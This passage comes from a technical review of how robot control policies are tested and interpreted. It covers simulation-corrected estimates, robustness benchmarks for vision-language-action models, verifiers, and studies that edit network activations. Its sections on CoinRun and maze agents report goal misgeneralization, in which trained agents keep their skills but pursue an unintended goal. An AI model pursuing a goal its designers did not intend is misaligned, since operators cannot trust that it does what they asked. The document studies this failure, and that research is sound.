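Badithela and colleagues correct for this difference by testing the policy on some of the same objects in both settings. Let Yᵢ be the real score for object i and fᵢ the simulated score. With n objects tested in both settings and N more tested only in simulation, their estimate of real performance is:

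(average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n pairs) + (average of fᵢ over all n + N objects)

Suppose the policy averages 80 per cent in simulation over all the objects, and on the paired objects it scores 82 per cent in simulation and 70 per cent in reality. The correction is −12 points, so the estimate is 68 per cent.

They tried the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested how well one policy, trained by imitation on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, would handle other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the average width of the 90 per cent interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their estimate, this saved more than a quarter of the real trials otherwise needed to reach that width. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For π₀, a larger policy also trained by imitation, the correlation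 was 0.59 and the saving about 20 per cent. When they left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials.

These savings are useful for estimating average performance, but they hardly help with rare accidents. If none of the 60 paired trials includes a collision in either setting, the engineers can't rule out that the real robot collides in up to 4.9 per cent of the cases where the simulated one doesn't. Adding a million simulated trials wouldn't change that limit, because it depends on the 60 real ones.

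### How the score depends on the test conditions

LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from very small changes in where the objects start, so a high score doesn't show that a policy can handle larger changes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language-action policies (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a text instruction and output robot actions. All three were trained by imitation and score above 90 per cent on the standard tasks. When they changed the positions of the objects, OpenVLA and π₀ dropped to zero, and π₀.₅ scored 38 per cent on its best group of tasks. In one test they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing.

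Some of the published scores were unreliable. LIBERO-PRO includes tests that change the task and the instruction together, but Chen and colleagues report that the released code gave the policy the old instruction and scored it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction would have failed. After they corrected this, π₀.₅ succeeded on 11 to 53 per cent of the changed tasks, depending on the task group, whereas the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 0 to 1 per cent. They also wrote a simple program that read the new instruction and was given the true positions of the objects. It succeeded in 90 out of 100 trials on the group where π₀.₅ scored 11 per cent, so those tasks were feasible.

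The fault doesn't affect the tests in which two objects trade places, because the instruction stays the same. In those tests, Chen and colleagues measured 9 to 47 per cent for π₀.₅ and 0 to 2 per cent for GR00T-N1.7, another VLA trained by imitation. The weakness is therefore real, but how bad it looks depends heavily on what the tester means by moving an object. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the layout by adding distracting objects or shifting the target, and π₀ still succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Other changes did far more damage:

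| Policy | Original | Objects rearranged | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 94.2% | 70.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 76.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to policies trained on rewards, because RIPT-VLA's developers fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning. It is still about as fragile as OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation, though one policy isn't enough to show whether reinforcement learning generally helps.

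Newer policies do better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent for its own policy, 2.1 points ahead of π₀.₅. So π₀.₅ scores about 86 per cent on LIBERO-Plus but between 9 and 47 per cent on the position swaps of another robustness benchmark. Both figures are correct, but an engineer could not use either to predict how the policy would perform in a particular factory.

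*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) measured how performance declines as the object a robot must pick up is moved farther along one of two directions on the table. It compared π₀.₅ with the paper's own policy, using 200 simulated trials at each distance. Both policies learned by imitation, but the paper's policy learned from about 130,000 generated demonstrations in which the objects stood in varied places.

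| Distance moved | π₀.₅, first / second direction | RageVLA, first / second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% / 92% | 98% / 100% |
| 14 cm | 60% / 61% | 88% / 94% |
| 21 cm | 40% / 19% | 91% / 84% |
| 28 cm | 11% / 7% | 87% / 50% |
| 35 cm | 0% / 0% | 45% / 26% |

π₀.₅ can therefore cope with small shifts, and its success drops off gradually instead of vanishing at the first disturbance. The last row needs some care, because half of the trials at 35 cm were impossible. In the first direction, for example, the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. On the trials that the robot could have completed, π₀.₅ still scored zero, while RageVLA scored 83 and 52 per cent. Singh and Kanjilal work for the company that built RageVLA, trained it only once and tested it only in simulation, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

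With the objects in their usual places, π₀.₅ succeeded in all 200 trials. The zero-failure bound correctly puts its failure rate in that layout below 1.5 per cent. Yet the policy failed every time when the object was 35 cm away. More trials in the usual layout would have tightened the bound without revealing these failures.

How a robot fails also matters for safety. Chen and colleagues watched 381 rollouts of π₀.₅ in which they had changed the scene or the instruction. In 69 per cent, the robot carried out a behaviour from its training, or a mixture of several. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27 per cent, and its movement was incoherent in only 4 per cent. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the robot accurately tracked a shifted object, but it was the wrong one. An observer who relied on jerky or hesitant movement as a warning sign would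 have missed most of these failures.

A robot can complete its task and still behave badly, for example by dragging a knife across the table before putting it in the right drawer. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) analyses successful rollouts under changed conditions because the success rate alone may hide worse behaviour.

### Searching for failures on purpose

All these benchmarks rely on changes that a person thought of. Falsification can automate the search for changes that cause failures. Engineers first need to score how close each rollout came to violating the safety property, because a result of "no collision" doesn't distinguish a near miss from a safe run. For the arm that must stay 10 centimetres from a person while moving, the score can be a margin: the smallest distance during the rollout minus 10 centimetres. A positive margin means the property held, and a rollout with a margin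 of 2 centimetres came closer to failure than one with 30. The program then alters the conditions of the closest runs, such as the person's path or the load in the gripper, and keeps the changes that reduce the margin. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) find that such margins are the most common way of scoring whole rollouts against a written rule.

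An unrestricted search for failures tends to find absurd ones, such as a person running at the robot arm at 10 metres per second. Adaptive stress testing looks for likelier failures by training a second policy as an adversary. At each time step in the simulator, the adversary chooses a disturbance. It earns reward if the tested policy fails and loses some for every improbable choice. Engineers could, for example, have it choose the timing and direction of pushes on a four-legged robot. A single shove that topples the robot is easy to find but unlikely to occur. The adversary earns more by finding several ordinary nudges that topple the robot by arriving at the wrong moments in its stride, and these failures are also more useful to the engineers.

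A list of failures doesn't say how often they would happen in use. Importance sampling can recover the rate if the engineers know how likely the conditions are. They test under conditions drawn from a distribution Q that makes trouble common, and weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P is the distribution in normal use:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [1 if trial i failed, otherwise 0] × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

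Suppose a warehouse robot meets an oily floor once in 10,000 journeys. The engineers make the floor oily in half of 1,000 simulated trials, so each oily trial has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the robot falls in 20 oily trials and no dry ones, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.0002/1,000, or four falls per million journeys. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would need to simulate about 250,000 journeys to see one fall.

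This gets around the zero-failure bound only if the engineers already know where the failures are. The 500 dry trials without a fall are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent on dry floors, about 1,500 times the estimate of four per million. To trust that estimate, the engineers need some other reason to believe that the robot practically never falls on a dry floor. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to assess the safety of a self-driving policy, but that any difference between the simulated and real distributions of conditions can bias the result.

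A search that comes back empty may only have looked in the wrong places, and an explanation of the policy could suggest better ones.

### Who decides that a rollout failed

Counting failures requires a way to recognise them. Wan and colleagues call anything that scores a robot's behaviour a "verifier", which is a much weaker sense of the word than formal proof. They compare roughly 150 verifiers by availability and credibility. A verifier is more available if its scores come early and often and take few resources to produce, and more credible if a high score is stronger evidence that the robot did the task.

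| Source of the verdict | Availability | What limits its credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Expensive and sparse | People can be subjective or inconsistent |
| A written rule | Cheap once the system knows the state of the scene | The rule, the measured state or the assumed physics may be wrong |
| A learned model | Cheap, with frequent scores on many tasks | The model may be inaccurate on unfamiliar behaviour |
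| Signals inside the policy, such as its own uncertainty | Almost free | They describe the policy and not the outcome |

Wan and colleagues conclude that credibility falls as availability rises, though this general tendency has exceptions. In a simulator, a rule that measures exactly how far a drawer has opened is easy to run and trustworthy about that one quantity, though someone had to build the simulator and write the rule. LIBERO's own success check is of this kind, but it tests only the final state, so it can't detect what the robot hit on the way.

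Learned verifiers are attractive for large test campaigns because no person could watch millions of rollouts. Some researchers also use a video model to generate the rollouts. This adds another possible error, since the generated video may show a success where the real robot would have failed. Human labels remain the usual reference for checking such systems, and Wan and colleagues trace how many of the cheaper verifiers are themselves trained on human verdicts. These verifiers become less reliable as the behaviour they judge moves further from their training examples, which is a problem for safety tests because they are meant to produce unfamiliar behaviour.

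Missed failures weaken the statistical bound. If the verifier detects a dangerous failure with probability d, a policy with failure rate p triggers an alarm in a fraction pd of the trials. After n trials without an alarm, the upper limit is about 3/n on pd, or 3/(nd) on p. With 3,000 such trials and a verifier that detects half of the failures, the limit on p is 0.2 per cent, twice the 0.1 per cent that a perfect verifier would give. Engineers can estimate d only for types of failure that they have already labelled. Robometer barely distinguished the wrong drawer from the right one, yet its good average accuracy would have suggested a high value of d. If the verifier never detects a certain type of failure, d is zero for that type, and trials without an alarm put no limit on how often it happens, however many are run.

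## What has been understood inside controllers trained by reinforcement learning?

Examining a controller's computations might reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. So far, researchers have made the most progress with agents that solve mazes and puzzles. For robots that move continuously, they have mostly studied very small networks, or described the robot's movements without examining the network itself.

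### Phases in a running robot

HalfCheetah is a standard simulated benchmark in which a flat robot with one front leg and one back leg earns reward for running forward. Its policy receives 17 numbers, such as the height and tilt of the torso and the angle and speed of each joint, and sets six joint torques. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) trained a policy with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 72,000 weights, to find out whether its running consists of recognisable phases.

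They recorded 5,000 time steps, placed similar states close together on a two-dimensional map and grouped neighbouring points into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they measured how unpredictable the next cluster was:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of time steps in cluster i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a step in cluster i is followed by one in cluster j. H is zero if the current cluster always determines the next one. Ten clusters gave the lowest H among the numbers tried, from 2 to 20.

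The clusters correspond to parts of a stride. The robot flies through the air, lands on its front leg, pulls in its rear leg, leans back and takes off again. Of the 546 time steps in the take-off phase, 276 led straight back to the start of the cycle. Another 244 led into a detour of four more phases, in which the robot leans further back, lands on its rear leg or both legs, and jumps again. For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted a readable model that predicts each torque as a sum of separate contributions from the 17 observations. Just before the detour, the torso's tipping speed contributed much more than usual, and they concluded that the policy uses it to switch between the two cycles.

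Yasui and colleagues describe the phases as something the policy has acquired internally, but they clustered the robot's observed states, not the network's activations. A hand-written controller that made the same body run would probably produce a similar cycle, because legs have to land and take off in some order. They also did not test the switch by intervening, for example by adding a small error to the measured tipping speed at take-off and checking whether the detour becomes more common. The readable models account for only 61 to 90 per cent of the variation in the torques, and they fit worst in the phase when the front leg hits the ground. The researchers attribute this to the sudden forces of impact, which a smooth model can't capture. The fit is acceptable for a general picture of how the robot runs, but a safety engineer would be particularly interested in the impacts.

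### Networks small enough to read

With a small enough network, researchers can inspect every neuron in a layer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, trained compact networks of six designs on HalfCheetah and on the easier task of holding a pendulum upright. For each neuron in one layer, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the robot's state that predicts the neuron's activation. Each path through the tree describes a situation in which the neuron responds in a particular way. (Other researchers turn a whole policy into such a tree, which can help with safety proofs.)

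In the most readable design, a sparse network called a neural circuit policy, one neuron followed the rhythm of the stride and another took extreme values when the robot was about to trip or flip forward. When the second neuron's activation indicated a forward flip, the robot's forward progress was higher than usual one step later (7.1 against 5.4) but lower by the fourth step (5.0 against 6.7). This is consistent with the robot tumbling forward and then being unable to keep running, so the neuron might serve as an early warning. However, only 59 per cent of the conditions inferred from a neuron's activation were true on HalfCheetah, and 47 per cent on the pendulum.

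The researchers tested their descriptions by removing neurons in only one policy, a different one that steers a simulated car along a lane. It learned from about 200,000 pairs of images and control commands, not by reinforcement learning. Two of its eight neurons depended mostly on the car's speed, and a third had no clear relation to anything the researchers measured, so they suspected that these three mattered little. With any one of the three removed, the car still drove at least 96.9 per cent of the route without a crash, whereas removing any one of the other five cut this to between 3 and 29 per cent. This is a good example of an intervention confirming a prediction based on a network's internals. However, the test covered only ordinary lane-following, so a neuron that matters only in an emergency would also have seemed unimportant.

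The earlier paper *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, Hasani and Grosu, 2018) took its network from the worm *C. elegans*. A circuit of nine classes of neurons makes the worm move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. The researchers kept the circuit's wiring and used random search to find connection strengths that earned a high reward on simple control tasks. One version learned to park a simulated rover, then parked a real one. In the pendulum task, plots of the neurons' activity suggested that one group stops the pendulum from falling to the left and a competing group stops it from falling to the right. The researchers did not silence either group to see whether the pendulum then fell to the predicted side.

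The wiring does show what information the circuit lacks. In the pendulum task, the circuit can take only two observed variables as input. When the researchers supplied the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the circuit balanced the pendulum, but the cart slowly drifted towards one end of its track. Replacing the angular velocity with the cart's position stopped the drift. An engineer could have predicted this problem from the list of inputs, without interpreting any neurons.

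| Controller | Observed variables | Outputs | What the researchers interpreted | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit, pendulum | 2 | 1 | 9 classes of neurons | Reward |
| Worm circuit, rover | 4 | 2 | 9 classes of neurons | Reward |
| Compact network, pendulum | 3 | 1 | 4 neurons | Reward |
| Compact network, HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 10 neurons | Reward |
| Compact network, driving | Camera image | 2 | 8 neurons | Recorded driving |
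| Standard network, HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | Observed states, no neurons | Reward |

### Agents that head for the wrong place

Games have let researchers study larger networks and ask what an agent is trying to reach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

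They call this goal misgeneralization. Under new conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward is correct, and an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing. Training never separated moving right from reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the fault much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Agents can confuse objects as well as positions. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

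A success rate can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, the standard agent reached the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned the right goal.

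The training algorithm in these experiments, PPO, trains an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Because the critic predicts reward, it might reveal the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the trained actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Someone relying on the critic would have correctly predicted that the agent ignores the coin, but wrongly predicted that it stops at the wall. After training, a robot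 runs only the actor, so engineers need to understand the actor itself.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) tried to make a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved performance, but with methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, in which case these methods couldn't detect that the coin was misplaced.

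### Editing the goal of a maze network

The same fault appears in mazes. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights and turns an image of the maze into one of five actions. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would do so, using only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese.

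About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly lines up with the maze. By looking at the grids, the researchers found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. If the agent uses these channels to locate the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should affect its choice only if the cheese is in a different place there. In tests on 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The first figure could be below 100 per cent even if the explanation is right, because the new position may lie in the same direction, or the agent may be ignoring the cheese anyway. But the second would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also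 carry other information that affects the agent's choices.

The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place of their choice. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities of the n moves that lead directly to the target and calculated their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

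In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the probability of each move towards the target averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a direct path of ten moves only about 3 per cent of the time, although it could still arrive after a wrong turn. Putting real cheese at the target drew the agent there more reliably than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding that difference did not make it more likely to go there.

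The maze and CoinRun agents fail in much the same way, but they seem to differ internally. The maze network represents the cheese even though the agent often goes elsewhere, while the CoinRun agent seems not to represent the coin. A likely reason is that the cheese moved around within a 5 × 5 area during training, so the agent had to locate it for the last few steps, whereas the coin was always next to the wall. Watching the agents miss their targets would not reveal this difference. Engineers can at least partly redirect the maze agent by editing the cheese channels, but the CoinRun agent seems to have no coin representation to edit.

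### Plans inside a puzzle-solving agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent called DRC plans ahead in this game, even though it learned to play without a built-in model of how its moves change the board.

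Researchers trained probes to read concepts relevant to planning from the agent's activations, and examined how plans form there. Intervening on these plans changed the agent's behaviour. During training, the plans emerged together with the ability to benefit from extra computation at test time, as one would expect if the agent uses that time to improve a plan. Its planning strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time, but this finding rests on a qualitative analysis, so it is less secure than the finding that the plans affect behaviour.

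If engineers could read a robot's plan in the same way, they could check before the robot moves whether the plan crosses a forbidden area. To argue that the robot is safe, they would also need to know how often it departs from that plan.

### Why these results may not carry over to robots

In a maze, an edit either changes the most probable move or doesn't, but a robot's torques and speeds vary continuously, so an explanation can be slightly wrong at every step. In the earlier example, a robot arm must not move within 10 centimetres of a person. If an explanation predicts the arm's speed to within 0.05 metres per second, the predicted position could be wrong by 5 centimetres after one second, which is half the minimum distance.

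Physics also makes interventions harder to interpret. An agent in a maze can turn back after a wrong step, but a few wrong torques may make a running robot fall. Its observations then soon differ from all those the researchers used to develop their explanation. An important neuron can also look unimportant if the policy corrects the error caused by removing it at the next time step. An edit of fixed strength may be too weak at one moment and too strong at another. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem in large robot policies by adjusting the strength while the robot moves.

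The maze and CoinRun agents choose each action from the current image alone. DRC carries information from one step to the next. Many robots also need memory, for instance to allow for a person who has just walked behind a shelf. Such a robot can respond differently to two identical observations, so an explanation of its policy has to cover whatever its memory might contain. Patching is also less conclusive, because replacing an activation at one time step leaves the older memories in place.

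The useful information may also be harder to find. Mini and colleagues could recognise the cheese channels by eye because each channel is a kind of map. A layer of 256 neurons in a HalfCheetah policy has no such layout, and several neurons may share a job. Suppose a policy sets an arm's speed by

speed = 0.5 × (1 − max(h₁, h₂))

and both neurons are at 0.9 because a person is near. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero sends the arm off at full speed. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites evidence that researchers who rank a network's parts one at a time can miss parts whose importance depends on others. The driving network has only 28 pairs of neurons to test. A layer of 256 has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three.

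### No studies of policies trained on generated rewards

No published study appears to examine the inside of a policy trained on reward code from a language model or on scores from a learned reward model. A more thorough search might find one, but for now this is the central gap in the evidence. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that robotics had received little interpretability work compared with vision and language. The newer studies that *RoboIRS* (2026) lists concern vision-language-action models, most of which learn by imitation.

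Interpretability methods should still work on policies trained on machine-generated rewards. A policy normally doesn't receive its reward while it runs, so researchers can use the same probes and interventions whatever the reward was. The findings may well differ, because the reward influences which shortcuts a policy learns. From behavior alone, it is hard to tell goal misgeneralization from the effect of a faulty reward. A robot may open the wrong drawer because the reward model gave that a high score, or because its training never separated the right drawer from some other cue.

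Luo and colleagues could separate these causes in the drawer task because they also trained control policies on the true opening of the drawer. They compared how the two groups of policies behaved, but not how the networks computed that behavior. The same policies would suit a first internal study, which could examine whether a policy that goes for the upper drawer still represents the position of the middle one, as the maze network represents cheese that the agent ignores. If it does, engineers might be able to redirect the arm by editing activations; otherwise, they would have to retrain the policy.

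## What has been understood inside large vision-language-action policies?

The most recent studies of robot policies' internals mostly examine VLAs. Researchers have edited VLAs' activations to make simulated and physical robot arms switch tasks or lift objects higher. It is less clear what these edits reveal about the unedited policy. The edited policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, so the findings apply to reward-tuned policies only by analogy.

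### How a VLA turns an instruction into movement

Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate images and text. This network becomes the policy's backbone, which processes the camera images and the instruction. Many VLAs add a smaller network, the action expert, which computes the robot's movements from the backbone's activations. In π₀.₅, the backbone has about 3 billion weights and the action expert has 300 million. Both have 18 layers, and the expert can use the backbone's activations at every layer.

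The expert produces 50 actions at a time. It starts from random noise and turns it into actions in ten steps, a method called flow matching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how developers train such an expert. They take a sequence of actions x₁ from a demonstration and some random noise x₀, and mix them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The expert receives the mixture, t, the camera images and the instruction, and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated actions.

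OpenVLA, which has no separate expert, represents each of the seven numbers in an action as one of 256 levels and outputs these levels one after another, like words in a sentence. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous numbers instead.

### Replaying one task in the scene of another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested whether a VLA moves towards an object or towards the place where the object usually is. They recorded the activations of π₀.₅'s action expert while the policy successfully performed one task. They then gave the policy the scene of another task and, at every time step, overwrote the activations in the expert's last two layers with the recorded ones. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task would use the new scene to find its object, while a policy that replays coordinates would follow the old path.

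To classify the result, they compared the direction of the robot's actions a with those from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The cosine is 1 for actions in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a positive Δ means the robot's actions are closer to task A. The main results leave out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Policy (all trained by imitation) | Episodes | Closer to A, without near-ties | Closer to A, with near-ties | Success on task B |
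|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the figures that include near-ties use the gripper's velocity instead of the action, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Still, 60 per cent of X-VLA's time steps were near-ties, so its 99.8 per cent figure covers only the other 40 per cent.

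Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low figure to the way it interleaves its backbone and expert. But they also used a weaker intervention on this policy. Because of how its code runs, they could overwrite only one component's contribution to each layer, and the other activations passed through unchanged. The 52.1 per cent also combines 78.6 per cent for injection into the expert with 25.6 per cent for injection into the backbone. The low figure therefore does not show that SmolVLA's actions depend more on objects.

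They repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm, using a π₀.₅ they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, injecting activations recorded during block stacking made the arm stack blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When the instruction was to stack blocks and the activations came from the toy task, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never performed the task it wasn't instructed to do in 49 trials without injection, and did so once in 48 trials with random activations of the same size.

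Finally, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and released. If another block was there, the arm picked it up instead. They conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to places in the workspace rather than to the objects in view.

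### Would an object-tracking policy pass the same test?

Consider a very simple controller that tracks an object perfectly. At each step, it moves the hand a tenth of the remaining distance:

move = 0.1 × (object position − hand position)

With the object at 50 centimetres and the hand at 0, the moves are 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, adding up to 50. If the recorded moves are replayed with the object at 62 centimetres, the hand still ends up at 50 and misses by 12. The test would classify this controller as bound to coordinates, although its only rule is to follow the object.

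Overwriting the last two layers of π₀.₅'s expert with recorded activations is almost the same as replaying recorded moves, because the network then only has to convert those activations into motor commands. Grant and colleagues report that if they also reuse the random noise from the recording, the policy reproduces the recorded action exactly, so the new camera images can't influence it. The physical trials reused the noise, so the arm would have gone to the old position however the policy had originally worked out where to go.

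Random activations of the same size don't produce task A, so the content of the recording matters. But this control doesn't show whether the policy originally followed the object or a fixed path, because a recording of task A would reproduce the movements of task A in either case.

In another control, which counts against the conclusion, the same policy received the original instruction without injection and reached for the moved object. The fine-tuned π₀.₅ can therefore adjust to a shift of 10 to 15 centimetres, and Grant and colleagues themselves say that the locking to coordinates is a property of the injected program.

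In the simulated experiments the replay was less exact, because the researchers drew fresh noise. When they mixed live and recorded activations in equal parts, 34 of 35 episodes were still closer to task A, even though the camera images could influence the action. This shows that the recorded activations strongly affect the action, but a mixture of commands for two tasks would pull the arm away from task B in any case. The classification is also lenient, since between 70 and 87 per cent of episodes still counted as following task A when the researchers shuffled the recorded time steps.

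Experiments without injection provide better evidence for the dependence on position. When Grant and colleagues changed the name of the object in the instruction but kept the scene the same, the arm's final position did not change significantly. On one task, π₀.₅ failed from all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive series, but succeeded from 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring series. In the perturbation benchmarks, some arms also reached for the place where an object used to stand. It is therefore plausible that π₀.₅ relies heavily on familiar positions, at least on these simulated tasks, but the 99.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how heavily. To find out, researchers could inject activations at an earlier layer, so that the remaining layers can still respond to the scene.

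### What the instruction contributes

Grant and colleagues did something similar in the backbone, with more convincing results. They replaced π₀.₅'s instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to one layer's activations at the instruction's positions. They had calculated this direction from the average difference between the real instruction and the filler. The expert still had to work out the movements from the live camera images.

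| Condition | Successes on the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler and the chosen task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler and a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler and another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

This is good evidence that the direction carries the goal. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5, whereas a pilot experiment had found no effect at layers 9 and 13, so π₀.₅ probably incorporates the instruction in its early layers. Related edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 8 of 30 episodes with the edit and 6 of 30 with only the filler. The researchers tested only goals that the policy could already achieve in the same scene, and they did not test whether the edit could override a conflicting instruction.

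A policy can have such a direction without understanding its instructions. Without any instruction, π₀.₅'s success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on tasks that share a scene, so it needs the text to choose between them. But when the instruction told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. A probe could distinguish the different kinds of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy, so the information is present in the network, but the policy doesn't use it as a person would expect.

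Wulff and Cangelosi tested how the wording of instructions affects π₀.₅ and the newer GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations, changed the instruction, and measured how well each policy still predicted the demonstrated actions. They then patched activations from the original run back in, one layer at a time. Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction, and even more to swapped directions such as "left" and "right". Synonyms and the names of objects that weren't in the scene had comparatively little effect. If the same holds during a real run, a robot asked for a missing object may carry out its usual task instead. However, Wulff and Cangelosi didn't run the policies in closed loop. They also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could show that changing a word affects the action, but not whether the new action is correct.

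They also tested a common shortcut. Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient:

effect ≈ (original activations − changed activations) · gradient

The gradient measures how much the prediction error would change with a tiny change in each activation. The estimates correlated strongly with the real effects in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.95) but hardly at all in π₀.₅ (r = 0.09). In several layers of π₀.₅, the estimated effect of swapped directions was almost zero when the real effect was large. An engineer who relied on these estimates to choose which layers to inspect could easily pick the wrong ones.

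### Steering speed and height

Researchers have also tried to adjust how a robot performs a task by controlling neurons with a recognisable meaning. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, researchers found which words in the backbone's vocabulary lay closest to each vector, and grouped neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "fast". They then held the activations of one group at a fixed value while the policy ran.

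In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 28 per cent further on average than the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from negligible to large depending on the settings. The researchers also fine-tuned π₀-FAST, a relative of π₀.₅, on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, recorded on a physical UR5 arm. With the "low" neurons switched on, the arm carried a toy lower than usual. The "high" neurons made little difference. Randomly chosen neurons also made little difference, so the effect of the "low" neurons depended on which neurons were chosen.

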